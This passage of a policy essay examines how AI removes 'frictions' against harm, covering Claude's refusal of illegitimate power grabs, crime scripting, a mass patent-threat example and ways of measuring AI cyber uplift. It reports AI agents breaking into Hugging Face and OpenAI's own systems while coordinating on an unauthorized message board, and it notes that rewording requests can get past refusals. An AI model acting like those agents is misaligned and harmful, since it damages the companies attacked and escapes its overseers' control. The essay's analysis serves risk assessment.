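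Askell and colleagues therefore want Claude to see itself as one, or perhaps many, of the "many hands" that such a plot requires. It should refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether an attempt to gain power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the methods are widely recognized as fair, whether courts, elections or the press can still hold the person to account, and whether the person is acting openly. Claude must never help with the most extreme and flagrant attempts. If it starts to become convinced that it should help someone gain outsized power, it should suspect manipulation.

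This makes refusal a deliberate friction, but refusal doesn't replace everything human participants could do. The passage doesn't call for Claude to stall, as the soldiers at the election commission did, or to warn anybody. The absolute prohibitions forbid Claude to take part in certain acts but don't require it to prevent them. A plotter whose AI refuses can look for another one, and the refusal doesn't restore the 64% chance of exposure.

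Many copies of one model also provide less protection than many people. If 50 people each have an independent 10% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 99.5%. If 50 copies of a model each have a 10% chance of refusing but all respond in the same way, that chance stays at 10%. The similarity helps when the model refuses reliably, since the plotter then loses all 50 workers at once. But while Colonel Kim could remember the first two requests when he heard the third, a plotter using a model can reword a request and try again in a new conversation. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past the refusal, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 92%.

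### Can AI strengthen the watchdogs?

AI could also make conspiracies easier to expose. An auditor could use it to check every invoice instead of a sample, and a journalist could use it to search thousands of contracts. AI workers may leave detailed logs, which can be better evidence than an accomplice's memory.

Amodei replies that countermeasures will work only if the defenders have comparably powerful AI. Even if rival governments are evenly matched, he adds, each could still repress its own population, which would have no such system. Another difficulty is that even a watchdog with excellent software can analyze only the records it can obtain, which insiders have often supplied. If the plotters control both the AI workers and their logs, an outside auditor may have nothing to examine. The objection is therefore stronger where the law gives independent auditors access than against a government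 that can deny it.

### Who decides what is legitimate?

A model that refuses illegitimate orders needs a standard of legitimacy, which its maker supplies. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, objects that a company in San Francisco has chosen the values for a product used in dozens of countries. Publishing those values makes them transparent but doesn't give the public any authority over them.

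Abiri points out that Anthropic had already tested an alternative in 2023, when it asked about 1,000 Americans to contribute principles for a model. The resulting principles overlapped with the company's own by only about half, which shows that public input is practical and can change the principles. But the differences Abiri reports are the public's greater emphasis on impartiality and accessibility, so they don't show that the public disagrees with Anthropic about coups.

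People who refuse orders also impose their own judgment, as the German commanders did in 1920. But soldiers and clerks get their ideas of right and wrong from many places, whereas one company can change the values of every copy of its model. Telling Claude to refuse Anthropic's own illegitimate requests helps only while Anthropic keeps training it to do so. The concern is smallest if the rule covers only acts that nearly everyone recognizes as illegitimate, such as ignoring court rulings or postponing a required election indefinitely, and greater for the vaguer cases that Askell and colleagues leave to Claude's judgment.

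The constitution also covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-access models. Abiri notes that the company told *Time* its models for the US military wouldn't necessarily have the same training. When the Defense Department demanded to use Claude for all lawful purposes in February 2026, Anthropic relied on its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The department responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

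Abiri concludes that legislatures, treaties and the public should set such limits, because the limits shouldn't depend on one chief executive standing firm. An army also has good reason to avoid a supplier that might disable its equipment during a war. But a model that obeys every order from its user and that its maker can't influence would provide none of the resistance that Yoon met from his own officers.

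## How to list the frictions behind a harm

A list of South Korea's safeguards against martial law would probably have included the National Assembly's vote and left out the colonel who controlled the airspace over Seoul. Natural frictions are easy to miss in this way, so finding them takes a method:

1. Name the harm and the people who might cause it.
2. Write the harm script.
3. Ask who fails at each step, and why.
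4. Record each friction by its kind, its size and who bears it.
5. Mark the binding step.

The first three steps are established practice in criminology. Cornish's *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* (1994) proposed writing out crimes as scripts, and Dehghanniri and Borrion's *Crime scripting* (2021) reviewed more than 100 scripts published between 1994 and 2018. Cybercrime was the most common subject, according to Madarie and colleagues (2024). AI companies do something similar for cyberattacks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, its members map the steps of an attack and look for bottlenecks that a model might ease. But they start from the most severe outcomes, so everyday harms get less attention.

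Steps 4 and 5 combine the criminologists' script with the kinds of friction and the idea of a single tightest point. They lack the script's track record.

### Writing the script

Cornish borrowed the idea of a script from cognitive science. People know how to behave in a restaurant because they have learned a sequence: go in, wait for a table, order, eat, pay and leave. He argued that practiced offenders have similar routines, which make their crimes look simpler than they are.

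He recommends starting from a general template in which the offender prepares, enters the setting, waits for the right conditions or creates them, works up to the crime, commits it, deals with the aftermath and leaves. The template makes gaps visible because an analyst has to write something under every heading. Without it, a script tends to reflect what its sources care about. For example, police who investigate car theft may pay most attention to how thieves disguise a car, because knowing this helps them identify it.

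The script also has to be specific. "Car theft" covers both a joyrider, who takes a fast car for one night and abandons it, and a professional, who has to disguise the car and find a buyer. The professional's hardest step may be one the joyrider never faces. Cornish therefore suggests starting with one actual incident and generalizing only as similar incidents accumulate.

Most steps have alternatives. Cornish divides professional car theft into five stages: theft, concealment, disguise, marketing and disposal. With two ways of doing each, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible routes, and with three ways there are 243. Many of these wouldn't work, and experienced thieves settle on a few. The others are still worth listing, because they show what thieves might switch to if someone blocks their usual route.

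### Recording the frictions

For the third step, Cornish listed the ways someone trying to steal a fast car could fail at each stage. Each failure points to a friction, which can be labelled as one of the seven kinds in the opening section. The friction's size should be given in dollars, hours or the share of people who could get past it, because "difficult" is too vague for later comparisons. The friction may fall on the offender, a helper, the victim or an honest person trying to do something similar.

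There are two ways to look for the binding step. One is to imagine that a single step stopped being an obstacle while the rest stayed as they were, and ask how much more often the harm would occur. The other is to look for unfinished work, which piles up in front of a bottleneck. Thieves with more stolen passwords than they can use are probably short of money mules. The binding step can differ between groups. A beginner may lack skill while an established gang lacks bank accounts, so a script may need to mark the binding step separately for each.

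### Finding frictions that nobody recorded

Natural frictions are hard to list mainly because they leave few records when they work, as when nobody attempts a burglary. Some of the work behind a crime is also too dull to attract attention. *Crime is boring* describes how much cybercrime depends on tedious maintenance, which criminals outsource to poorly paid contractors.

Surden suggests a thought experiment for finding such obstacles before a new technology spreads. Policymakers treat whatever restrains an unwanted act as if it were a law, and ask what right that law would protect. A rough version is to ask whether people would demand a law if anyone could do the act to anyone else without effort or expense. If they would, and no such law exists, some other obstacle is probably restraining the act. Five kinds of evidence can help identify it.

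A list of frictions can start with free or unlimited services, because whoever offers one has usually guessed how many people will bother to use it. Mowshowitz mentions free samples, discounts for people who take the trouble to find them, and inboxes open to any stranger. Courts similarly assume that many defendants won't respond. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that American debt collection lawsuits rose from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, and that more than 70% of defendants lose because they never respond. At that rate, about 2.8 million cases a year go uncontested. If AI helped a tenth of those defendants respond, the courts would have 280,000 more disputes to settle each year. The effort of responding saves the courts time, but it also means that people lose cases over money they may not owe.

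Rules that officials hardly ever enforce are another clue to a friction. Suppose a city has used its rule against abusive public records requests twice in ten years. The rule may have deterred people, or staff may have missed the breaches. But if the penalty is mild and abuse would be obvious, people more likely held back because writing hundreds of requests was tiresome.

Failed and abandoned attempts show frictions more directly. The Lancashire teenager who tried to join Islamic State couldn't tell whether the gun he had ordered was real, and later had no bank card to book another flight. Neither obstacle would be obvious from a list of counterterrorism laws. Abandoned attempts are harder to find, but they may leave traces such as half-completed registrations or unanswered advertisements for accomplices.

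Offenders can explain some of the remaining frictions. Cornish advises interviewers to ask about a particular crime, let the person tell the story, and then probe for missing stages. Questions about imaginary crimes elicit fewer of the mistakes and improvisations that show what was hard. He also notes that people who have practiced a skill until it is automatic may struggle to recall the separate steps. Beginners may therefore describe a friction better than experts, who got past it years ago.

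Finally, an earlier technology may have removed a similar friction. In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. Curl and colleagues explain that digital search could have made this cheaper, but there were also far more documents to search, and lawyers could use large requests to run up an opponent's costs. An association of defense lawyers estimated that parties produced more than 1,000 pages for each page shown at trial. Among the 200 largest US companies, average spending on major cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues say the evidence is too limited to show that digitization caused the increase. It still suggests a friction to look for, since the labor of handling paper may have limited how much one side could demand of the other.

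### Frictions that limit growth

A harm script describes one offense, but a harm becomes common only if people can repeat it. *Silicon Den*, by Ross Anderson and colleagues, models how a harm grows from one offense to many, and compares cybercriminals to the founders of technology startups. Hughes and colleagues summarize the model as six stages. Ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, is a convenient example.

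| Stage | Question | Illustration: ransomware |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | What made the crime possible? | Businesses depend on networked computers, and can pay in cryptocurrency |
| Barriers to entry | What does a newcomer need? | Malicious software and a way into a network |
| Paths to scale | How can one success become many? | Renting the software to other criminals |
| Bottlenecks | What slows the growth? | Negotiating with each victim |
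| Absent defenders | Why does nobody stop it? | The criminals live where foreign police can't arrest them |
| Saturation | What finally limits it? | Gangs compete for the same vulnerable businesses |

The model adds obstacles that a single offender might never meet. Someone who sends one threatening letter can deal with the reply, but someone who sends 16,000 needs a system for replies. Expansion also takes money. According to Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers, criminals can't raise venture capital, so they have to run a startup on "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". They must pay for new tools out of profits, which slows down even a gang whose script works well.

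People outside the script also matter in the last two stages. Defenders may arrive late, and competitors can use up the supply of victims or make them more suspicious, a complaint that members of criminal forums made about automated messages.

### A worked example: mass-produced legal threats

The harm in this example is a campaign to sell settlements to thousands of small businesses by threatening them with lawsuits that no one seriously intends to file. The people who might do this want money and can find a lawyer to help. Someone who wants to ruin a competitor or silence a critic would need a different script.

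A patent-licensing campaign from before ChatGPT provides a baseline. In September 2012 MPHJ Technology Investments, a company with one owner, acquired four patents on sending scanned documents over a computer network. By June 2013 it had written to businesses in all fifty states, choosing only those with fewer than 100 employees, according to the US Federal Trade Commission's draft complaint (2014). PatLit, a blog about patent lawsuits, reports that about 16,465 businesses received a first letter, more than 10,000 a second and almost 5,000 a third. A license cost $1,200 per employee.

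The FTC alleged that MPHJ falsely told recipients that many other companies had already paid. MPHJ's law firm threatened to sue more than 4,800 businesses, giving each a two-week deadline and a draft complaint that was usually addressed to the nearest federal court. Nobody filed any of these lawsuits. MPHJ and the law firm settled with the FTC in November 2014 and agreed to stop making deceptive claims.

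| Step | Old friction | Kind | Size | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain a legal claim | Few claims could apply to thousands of businesses | Money, skill | Four patents were enough | Sender |
| Find targets | Someone must collect addresses and staff numbers | Tedium | Perhaps minutes per business by hand | Sender |
| Write the letters | Each has to sound like a lawyer's work | Skill, tedium | Almost nothing per letter with a template | Sender |
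| Get a lawyer's name on them | A lawyer may refuse | Other people's help | One firm was enough | Sender and lawyer |
| Answer replies | Recipients ask different questions | Time | Grows with the number of replies | Both sides |
| **Get recipients to pay (binding step)** | A lawsuit would cost the sender more than it could earn, so the threat is hard to believe | Money | About $500,000 per side for a small patent case | Sender |
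| Keep the money | Mass mailings attract regulators | Exposure | After the settlement, up to $16,000 per violation | Sender |

The sales figures are the best evidence of which step limited the harm. Greenberg Traurig's *Consent order settles FTC complaint against patent assertion entity* (2014) says MPHJ sent the first 7,366 letters before it had sold any licenses, and that it had sold two by February 2013. Venable's *FTC Settles First "Patent Troll" Consumer Protection Action* (2014) says the letters and draft complaints were essentially identical for every recipient. Writing them therefore wasn't the obstacle, and a tool that only wrote them faster would have added little.

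The campaign may not have lost money, even with few sales. A business with 20 employees would owe $24,000 at the full price. If printing and postage cost $1 per letter, that one sale would pay for 24,000 letters, though not for the patents or the lawyers. The threats were common because they were cheap to send, but the difficulty of getting paid limited how much money they brought in.

A recipient who considers only the money should pay if

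*D* < *q* × *C*

where *D* is the demand, *q* the chance that the sender really sues and *C* the cost of a defense. Curl and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which patent cases worth less than $1 million typically cost each side $500,000. With a $24,000 demand, paying makes sense only if the chance of a lawsuit is above 4.8%. (Most recipients would settle long before spending $500,000, which lowers *C* and makes paying harder to justify.) A sender would be foolish to spend half a million dollars to collect $24,000, and a patent lawyer could explain that in an hour. But a small business may have no lawyer to ask. The sender's legal costs therefore protect recipients, while the recipients' own legal costs leave them exposed.

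Cheaper legal work could matter at this step. Mowshowitz predicts that threats to sue will become credible once AI makes filing easy, which would raise *q*. AI could also tell recipients that they are facing a bluff. The script doesn't show which effect is larger, but it does show where someone should measure them.

Listing alternatives reveals a route that requires no persuasion. If claims are cheap enough to file, a sender could sue everyone and collect from those who never respond, as many debt collectors already do. The important frictions would then be filing fees, the need for a lawyer's signature and the risk of a judge's penalty, none of which limited MPHJ's letters.

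The growth model adds a few more. Scanners were common in offices, so MPHJ had many targets. It wrote under the names of dozens of shell companies, which probably delayed saturation by making it harder for recipients to find one another's complaints. Defenders were slow because the FTC had never used its consumer protection powers against a company of this kind.

### Blind spots

Records and interviews mostly cover offenders who were caught. Suppose 80 people commit a crime alone and 20 commit it in well-organized groups, and the police catch half of those acting alone and one in 20 of those in groups. A prison interviewer would meet 40 people who acted alone and one who acted in a group, and might conclude that organization hardly mattered.

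People stopped by natural frictions are even harder to find, since someone who gave up after an afternoon has no reason to tell a researcher. Researchers can partly make up for this by asking people who do the same work legally. A patent lawyer knows what a lawsuit costs, and a marketing company knows how long it takes to build a mailing list. But they can't say much about fear of arrest or the difficulty of finding accomplices.

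Another problem is that a rare harm may have too few cases to reveal a typical sequence. Henriksen and Keatley (2026) describe this problem in *Beyond the data set* for murders that follow the abduction of a child, which seldom show clear statistical patterns. If a harm has never happened, the analyst has to imagine the whole script.

The most serious gap in a list is a route that nobody has imagined. Missing a friction makes a harm look easier than it is, but missing a route may lead an analyst to rely on an obstacle that offenders can avoid. In the legal-threats example, a script that ends in court leaves out the sender who reports a business's web page to its hosting company for copyright infringement. The host may remove the page before checking the claim, so the sender can demand money to withdraw the complaint without ever going to court. People from neighboring trades are more likely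 than another patent law expert to think of such routes. The list also needs revising when circumstances change, not only when a new model comes out. If many honest programmers lost their jobs in countries with weak law enforcement, a possibility Miessler raises, every technical step would be as hard as before, but more people able to complete it would have a reason to try.

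## How to measure which frictions AI removes

A harm script shows where offenders face obstacles, but an analyst still has to measure how much AI reduces each one. Cybersecurity researchers have made the most progress on this, partly because they can safely let a model attack a copy of a computer network.

### Google DeepMind's bottleneck analysis

In March 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a method based on what attacks cost. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, argued that the main danger was a collapse in the cost of stages that had been slow, expensive or dependent on rare skills. Their method has four parts:

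1. **Choose a basket of attacks.** Statisticians measure inflation by pricing a basket of typical goods. Rodriguez and colleagues chose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks through previously unknown software flaws. They drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks.
2. **Find the costly phases.** They studied Google's records of real breaches, and asked ten of the company's security experts what it would take to repeat 13 major attacks without AI. They converted working days into dollars at $500,000 a year, and called any phase that took at least 10% of the total a bottleneck.
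3. **Test a model on those phases.** They used 50 hacking challenges from an outside company, which had kept them private so that models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training.
4. **Score the savings.** The test results feed into a "cost differential score", which estimates how much cheaper the model could make an attack.

Preparing the malicious software was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks and accounted for 36% of the cost on average. Researching the target was a bottleneck in seven and accounted for 19%. If AI made both steps free, an attack with these average shares would still cost 45% as much as before.

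However, the costly phases aren't always the ones that stop an attacker. The experts had to assume that a typical Google security specialist was carrying out the attack, but a beginner might find a cheap phase impossible. A phase that takes 2% of the budget can also stop the attack if it needs an accomplice. The averages are also sensitive to single cases, as when the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020 raised the average cost of the final phase from $16,500 to $525,000.

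In *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) first tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of their 50 challenges, including only one of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was highest at staying hidden (40%) and lowest at exploiting software flaws (about 6%). They concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

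That result was out of date within months. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), by November Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, though the company counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 10 to 200 attempts succeeded. The model solved none of 13 new challenges that required a complete attack.

### From single steps to real intrusions

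Other models were completing whole attacks by the following spring. Anterola and colleagues compiled results from the simulated 32-step corporate attack described earlier. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. In April GPT-5.5 averaged 22 and finished two runs in ten, while Mythos Preview finished six. Counting only completed attacks would have shown no progress before April, although the number of steps completed had been rising since 2024. A computing budget that gave models ten times as much text to work with improved their performance by up to 59%, so a score means little unless the tester reports the budget.

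In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on an unauthorized message board. The agents also compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure, according to a company presentation that Redwood Research summarizes.

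*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an overview from November, still concludes that models can't complete an entire attack on a well-defended target by themselves. That is hard to maintain after the Hugging Face break-in, unless "well-defended" excludes a working technology company. It is safer to assume that attackers' lack of technical skill no longer protects such companies if the attackers have a large computing budget and the best models without safeguards. The incident doesn't show how many criminals have both.

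### What each instrument can show

| Instrument | What it shows well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Whether a model can do a step, and how fast models are improving | How people use the model, and steps away from a screen |
| Randomized uplift trials | How much a model helps people do a task | Rare successes, newer models and real criminals |
| Expert estimates in risk models | How changes at several steps combine | Anything the experts misjudge or leave out |
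| Prices in criminal markets | Which services are becoming scarce or plentiful | Why the price changed |
| Incident reports | Harm that has happened | Unreported cases, and AI that nobody noticed |
| Studies of actual use | Which steps offenders use AI for | Closed groups, and people who keep quiet |

Automated tests are easy to repeat and cover many skills, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that they reproduce the back-and-forth of real misuse poorly. Uplift trials come closer because they compare people who have a model with people who don't. But they are slow, and the trial with 153 beginners showed that when few people succeed, a trial may be unable to detect even a doubling of the success rate.

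Researchers use risk models to try to connect such results to harm. Murray and colleagues, several of them at the research organization SaferAI, first used past records to estimate how much harm each kind of attack would cause without AI. They then asked experts how the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage would change if an AI model could solve a particular test problem. Finally, they used Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many combinations of values from the experts' ranges, to produce a spread of possible losses.

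Only nine of the 43 experts approached took part, and they covered just one of the nine kinds of attack. Language models playing experts provided estimates for the other eight. Where both groups gave estimates, their probabilities differed by less than 6% on average. But the language models' figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the resulting increases in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. One human expert's figure with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the starting value. The models also leave out how defenders would respond.

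The starting value matters just as much. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (range: $100 billion to $1 trillion). A model that started from the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 would produce a total about 30 times smaller. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns against settling too early on simplified risk scores. At present, these models are more useful for comparing steps than for predicting total losses.

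Prices can reveal changes that a laboratory test would miss. For example, a falling price for stolen passwords and a rising price for money mules would suggest that cashing out is the limiting step. But prices also change when police arrest a major supplier, and some advertisements come from sellers who never deliver.

### Capability, adoption and harm

Criminals might not use a capability that a model has, or might use it without causing more harm. If AI doubles an offender's chance of success and one offender in ten uses it, total harm rises by only 10%. If AI helps with a step that wasn't limiting anyone, harm may not rise at all. Hughes and colleagues give the example of Rowhammer, a highly complex attack that is largely absent from real cybercrime.

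*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about AI adoption at each step of fraud. It analyzes nearly 68,000 posts and 305,000 comments written between 2018 and January 2026 in nine fraud communities on Dread, a dark-web forum. It sorts the communities into six stages, from technical tools to money laundering. Generative AI had spread quickly through the communities that share hacking skills, stolen card data and fraud methods, but had spread very little through those concerned with forged documents, banks and laundering.

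This fits the earlier evidence that AI has helped with persuasion more than with cashing out. But launderers may say less in public. Their community had 1,626 posts, compared with 31,133 in the general fraud community. People can also discuss AI without using it, and some users may never mention it.

Downloads of software tools can provide an earlier warning. In December 2024 somebody published an unofficial tool that let AI agents use Google Calendar. Stein notes that Anthropic added its own version four months later and OpenAI eight months later. Downloads of a similar tool for moving money could reveal a change before victims report losses, though a download doesn't prove that anyone ran the tool.

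Harm can also occur before criminals adopt anything. No criminal gang had to take up AI for agents to break into Hugging Face.

### Combining the evidence: the legal threats again

These instruments measure different parts of the path from a capable model to a victim, so an analyst has to combine them:

1. Estimate each step before and after AI.
2. Work out the binding step again.
3. Check how far the answer changes if the same people can pass several steps.
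4. Choose an indicator that would show which estimate is right.

The campaign of mass-produced legal threats shows how this works. All the numbers in the next two tables are invented.

| One sender, one year | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Letters the sender can address and write | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Letters a lawyer will put their name to | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Letters whose replies the sender can handle | 15,000 | 1,500,000 |
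| **Letters sent (the lowest of the three)** | **10,000** | **20,000** |
| Recipients who pay | 1 in 1,000 | Unknown |

A timed trial could provide the first row, and interviews with lawyers the second. A test of letter-writing alone would suggest a hundredfold increase in letters, but the number only doubles, because the need for a lawyer's name replaces the work of preparing letters as the limit on volume. Getting recipients to pay is still the tightest limit, since making every recipient pay would multiply payments by 1,000, while removing the limit on lawyers would multiply them by 50.

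AI could lower or raise the share of recipients who pay. It could fall to perhaps one in 4,000 if recipients ask a chatbot and learn that the threat is a bluff, or rise to perhaps one in 100 if AI makes lawsuits so cheap that senders file them.

The total also depends on how many people can run a campaign. Suppose 1,000 people would like to, and ten do. Two different explanations would fit that count. In the first, one in ten people can manage the paperwork, one in ten can find a willing lawyer, and the two abilities are unrelated. If AI does the paperwork, the number of campaigns rises from ten to 100. In the second, only ten people can find a lawyer, and all ten can already manage the paperwork, so AI adds no campaigns.

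| Payments per year, all senders | Same people can do both | Abilities unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 100 |
| With AI, 1 in 4,000 recipients pay | 50 | 500 |
| With AI, 1 in 1,000 pay | 200 | 2,000 |
| With AI, 1 in 100 pay | 2,000 | 20,000 |

The results range from half the original harm to 200 times as much. A single average would hide that nearly all the uncertainty comes from whether recipients believe the threat and whether willing lawyers are scarce.

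Researchers could estimate the share of threatened lawsuits that senders actually file by comparing letters with court records. This share would be a better indicator than the number of letters, because each sender's output doubles in every case. For MPHJ the share was zero. Paying the $24,000 demand would have made financial sense for a business only if the share were at least about 5%, or nearly 10% if AI halved the cost of a defense. To find out whether lawyers are scarce, researchers could count the new law firms that appear on such letters.

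### When to redo the inventory

Google DeepMind repeats its risk assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends updating the description of a threat after new incidents, research or intelligence about attackers. An inventory of frictions needs a wider set of triggers, because a friction can weaken without any new model:

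- **A model does something new.** It completes a step that the inventory lists as too hard, or a whole chain for the first time.
- **A test becomes too easy.** When Murray and colleagues used the hacking test Cybench, the best model they considered solved 55% of it. By July 2026 the top score was about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues rejected the test because it could no longer distinguish between strong models.
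- **Access widens.** A company removes a restriction, the price falls sharply, or a model that anyone can download catches up.
- **The evidence changes.** The chosen indicator reaches its warning level, or an incident follows a route that the script left out.
- **Circumstances change.** A new payment system, a change in the law or a wave of layoffs alters who can pass a step or wants to try.

A fixed deadline is also useful, since an analyst may not notice any of these. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models went from apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 to expert-level ones in 2025, and models anyone can download trail the leading closed models by four to eight months. A review every four months would therefore be reasonable for steps that happen on a screen. Once a year may be enough for steps that depend on physical work, unless automation reaches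 them sooner.

The analyst can update an estimate by re-estimating only the step that changed and then recalculating the whole chain, since a different step may now be the binding one. The analyst should keep the original version on file as a fixed baseline for later comparisons.

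## How to decide which lost frictions to replace

Most friction just wastes time and money. It is often hardest on poor people, who can't pay someone else to deal with it; ill people, who find every form and phone call harder; and honest people, who won't lie to get through faster. An inventory can show that AI has removed a friction, but someone still has to decide whether to replace it.

### The case for letting friction go

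The economist Richard Thaler coined the term "sludge" for the friction people meet when they try to get something done. Sunstein (2019), in *Sludge and Ordeals*, reports that Americans spent 9.78 billion hours on federal paperwork in 2015, worth $195.6 billion at $20 an hour. All 2.7 million residents of Chicago, working 40 hours a week for a year, would have finished less than 60% of it.

Sunstein draws on the public policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, who divide such administrative burdens into the work of learning what is available, the work of complying with the requirements, and the psychological strain of frustration and stigma. AI can greatly reduce the first two. It may do less about stigma, though asking a chatbot for help is probably less humiliating than asking a clerk.

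Even a small burden can stop many people. In one experiment that Sunstein describes, people thought there was about an 80% chance that they would mail in a form within 30 days to claim money, but only 31% did. Reminders made no difference, but removing the need to print and sign a page raised the rate to about 54%. Officials who ask people whether they would put up with a new friction will therefore underestimate how many people it stops.

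Friction can also keep people from using the law. New York has a check-box form for people sued by creditors, but it includes a question about "laches", a defense based on unreasonable delay. Curl and colleagues describe how the nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to explain the form, then had to go to court because such help might count as practicing law without a license. Upsolve won an injunction but lost it on appeal. A chatbot could explain the form to anyone, so fewer defendants with a good defense would lose because they couldn't understand it.

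Sunstein accepts that sludge can serve legitimate purposes, such as keeping ineligible people out of a program, restraining impulses, protecting privacy, directing a benefit to those who need it most, and giving officials useful information. He thinks these defenses are usually weaker in practice than in principle, and he wants agencies to compare each burden's costs with its benefits and ask who bears the costs. *Sludge Audits* (Sunstein, 2020) defines sludge more narrowly as excessive or unjustified friction, so anyone who calls a form sludge in that sense has already decided that it should go.

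### Restoring the old balance

The legal scholar Orin Kerr argues in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2011) that American courts already adjust the rules for police searches to restore the balance that new technology upsets. When technology makes evidence much easier to obtain, the Supreme Court tends to tighten the rules, and when technology makes it much harder, the Court tends to loosen them. Cars helped criminals, for example, and police can search a car without the warrant they would need for a house. Kerr compares judges to drivers who keep a steady speed through mountains by pressing the gas uphill and easing off downhill.

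Kerr's best argument for this method is that judges know little about how a new rule will work but have long experience with the old one. Someone who was comfortable in a light jacket and hears that the temperature has dropped 15 degrees picks a heavier one without calculating heat transfer. The old balance gives judges a similar reference point, though Kerr admits that it shows them the direction of the adjustment and is little help with the size.

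The ruling in *Chatrie* on phone location data has the same limitation. It gives people more protection, but how strict a warrant must be is still open. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the police's warrant was good enough, as WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) explains. The police had first sought more data on all 19 phones near the credit union, and settled for nine only because Google insisted.

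According to Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment*, Kerr has since said that the Court adopted equilibrium-adjustment as its method in earlier rulings on phones. Slobogin (2011), in *An Original Take on Originalism*, objects that the theory doesn't easily explain many of the Court's cases or help with the hardest ones.

Kerr also advises courts to wait until a technology and its uses have settled. The Supreme Court decided its first wiretapping case in 1928, when telephones were fairly new, and held that the Fourth Amendment didn't apply. It reversed itself in 1967, after the telephone had become far more important to private life. Until a technology settles, Kerr would leave the rules to legislatures, which can revise them more easily. AI may not settle soon enough for this advice to work, which is a reason to write rules that expire.

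Restoration makes most sense when someone chose the old balance. The Fourth Amendment was meant to limit the government's power to search, so a judge who restores that limit can claim to be following a decision. But nobody decided how tedious it should be to write a lawsuit. The old level of a purely natural friction shows what people were used to, which may have been bad.

### Choosing afresh

If the old level was an accident, it would be the best one only by coincidence. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) uses this idea to detect status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. It cites a study in which California electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with reliable service, 60% preferred what they had, and about 6% wanted the cheaper, less reliable service that others had. Of the customers with less reliable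 service, 58% preferred what they had, and about 6% wanted the more reliable kind.

The reversal test applies to anyone who thinks that changing some quantity would make things worse. If they think changing it in the opposite direction would also make things worse, they need to explain why the present level is the best. Suppose AI cuts the cost of bringing a lawsuit from $5,000 to $500, and a judge thinks this is a mistake. If the judge doesn't think $50,000 would have been better than $5,000, they should explain what was right about $5,000.

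Bostrom and Ord's Double Reversal Test applies when an outside force changes the quantity. Suppose the judge persuades the legislature to add a $4,500 fee that cancels the saving from AI. Years later, a ban on legal chatbots brings back the old labor cost, so a lawsuit costs $9,500. If the judge would keep the fee, the judge must think lawsuits were too cheap even before AI. If the judge would drop it, the fee was meant to preserve the old total, which still needs a justification.

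The challenge can have a good answer. Bostrom and Ord see little point in making everyone four inches taller, because clothes, buildings and vehicles are built for people's current heights. Similarly, legislatures set the number of judges when lawsuits were expensive. The old cost may never have been ideal, but the courts had adapted to it, and a sudden drop would overwhelm them. This is a good reason to give courts time to adapt, but a weak one for keeping lawsuits expensive forever.

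Bostrom and Ord also concede that the test is less decisive for large changes, since the best value is more likely to lie between the old and new values when they are far apart. AI can reduce a friction a hundredfold, so someone can sensibly believe that the old level was too high and the new one is too low.

### Chesterton's fence

The best-known warning against hasty removal comes from the English writer G. K. Chesterton. In a 1929 book, he imagined a reformer who finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. Chesterton would not allow this until the reformer could explain what the fence was for.

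His argument depends on somebody having had a reason to build the fence, since fences don't grow by themselves. It works well for deliberate frictions. But nobody designed a natural friction, so looking for its original purpose is a waste of time. It is more useful to ask what has come to depend on it, as shops' generous returns policies depend on the nuisance of returning things.

AI also removes frictions before anyone can object. If the resulting damage would be easy to repair, it is reasonable to leave the friction unreplaced and watch what happens. If the damage would be hard to repair, the closest equivalent to Chesterton's advice about the fence is a temporary replacement while someone investigates. Whoever builds the replacement should record its purpose so that a later reformer doesn't have to guess.

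### Strengthening defenses instead

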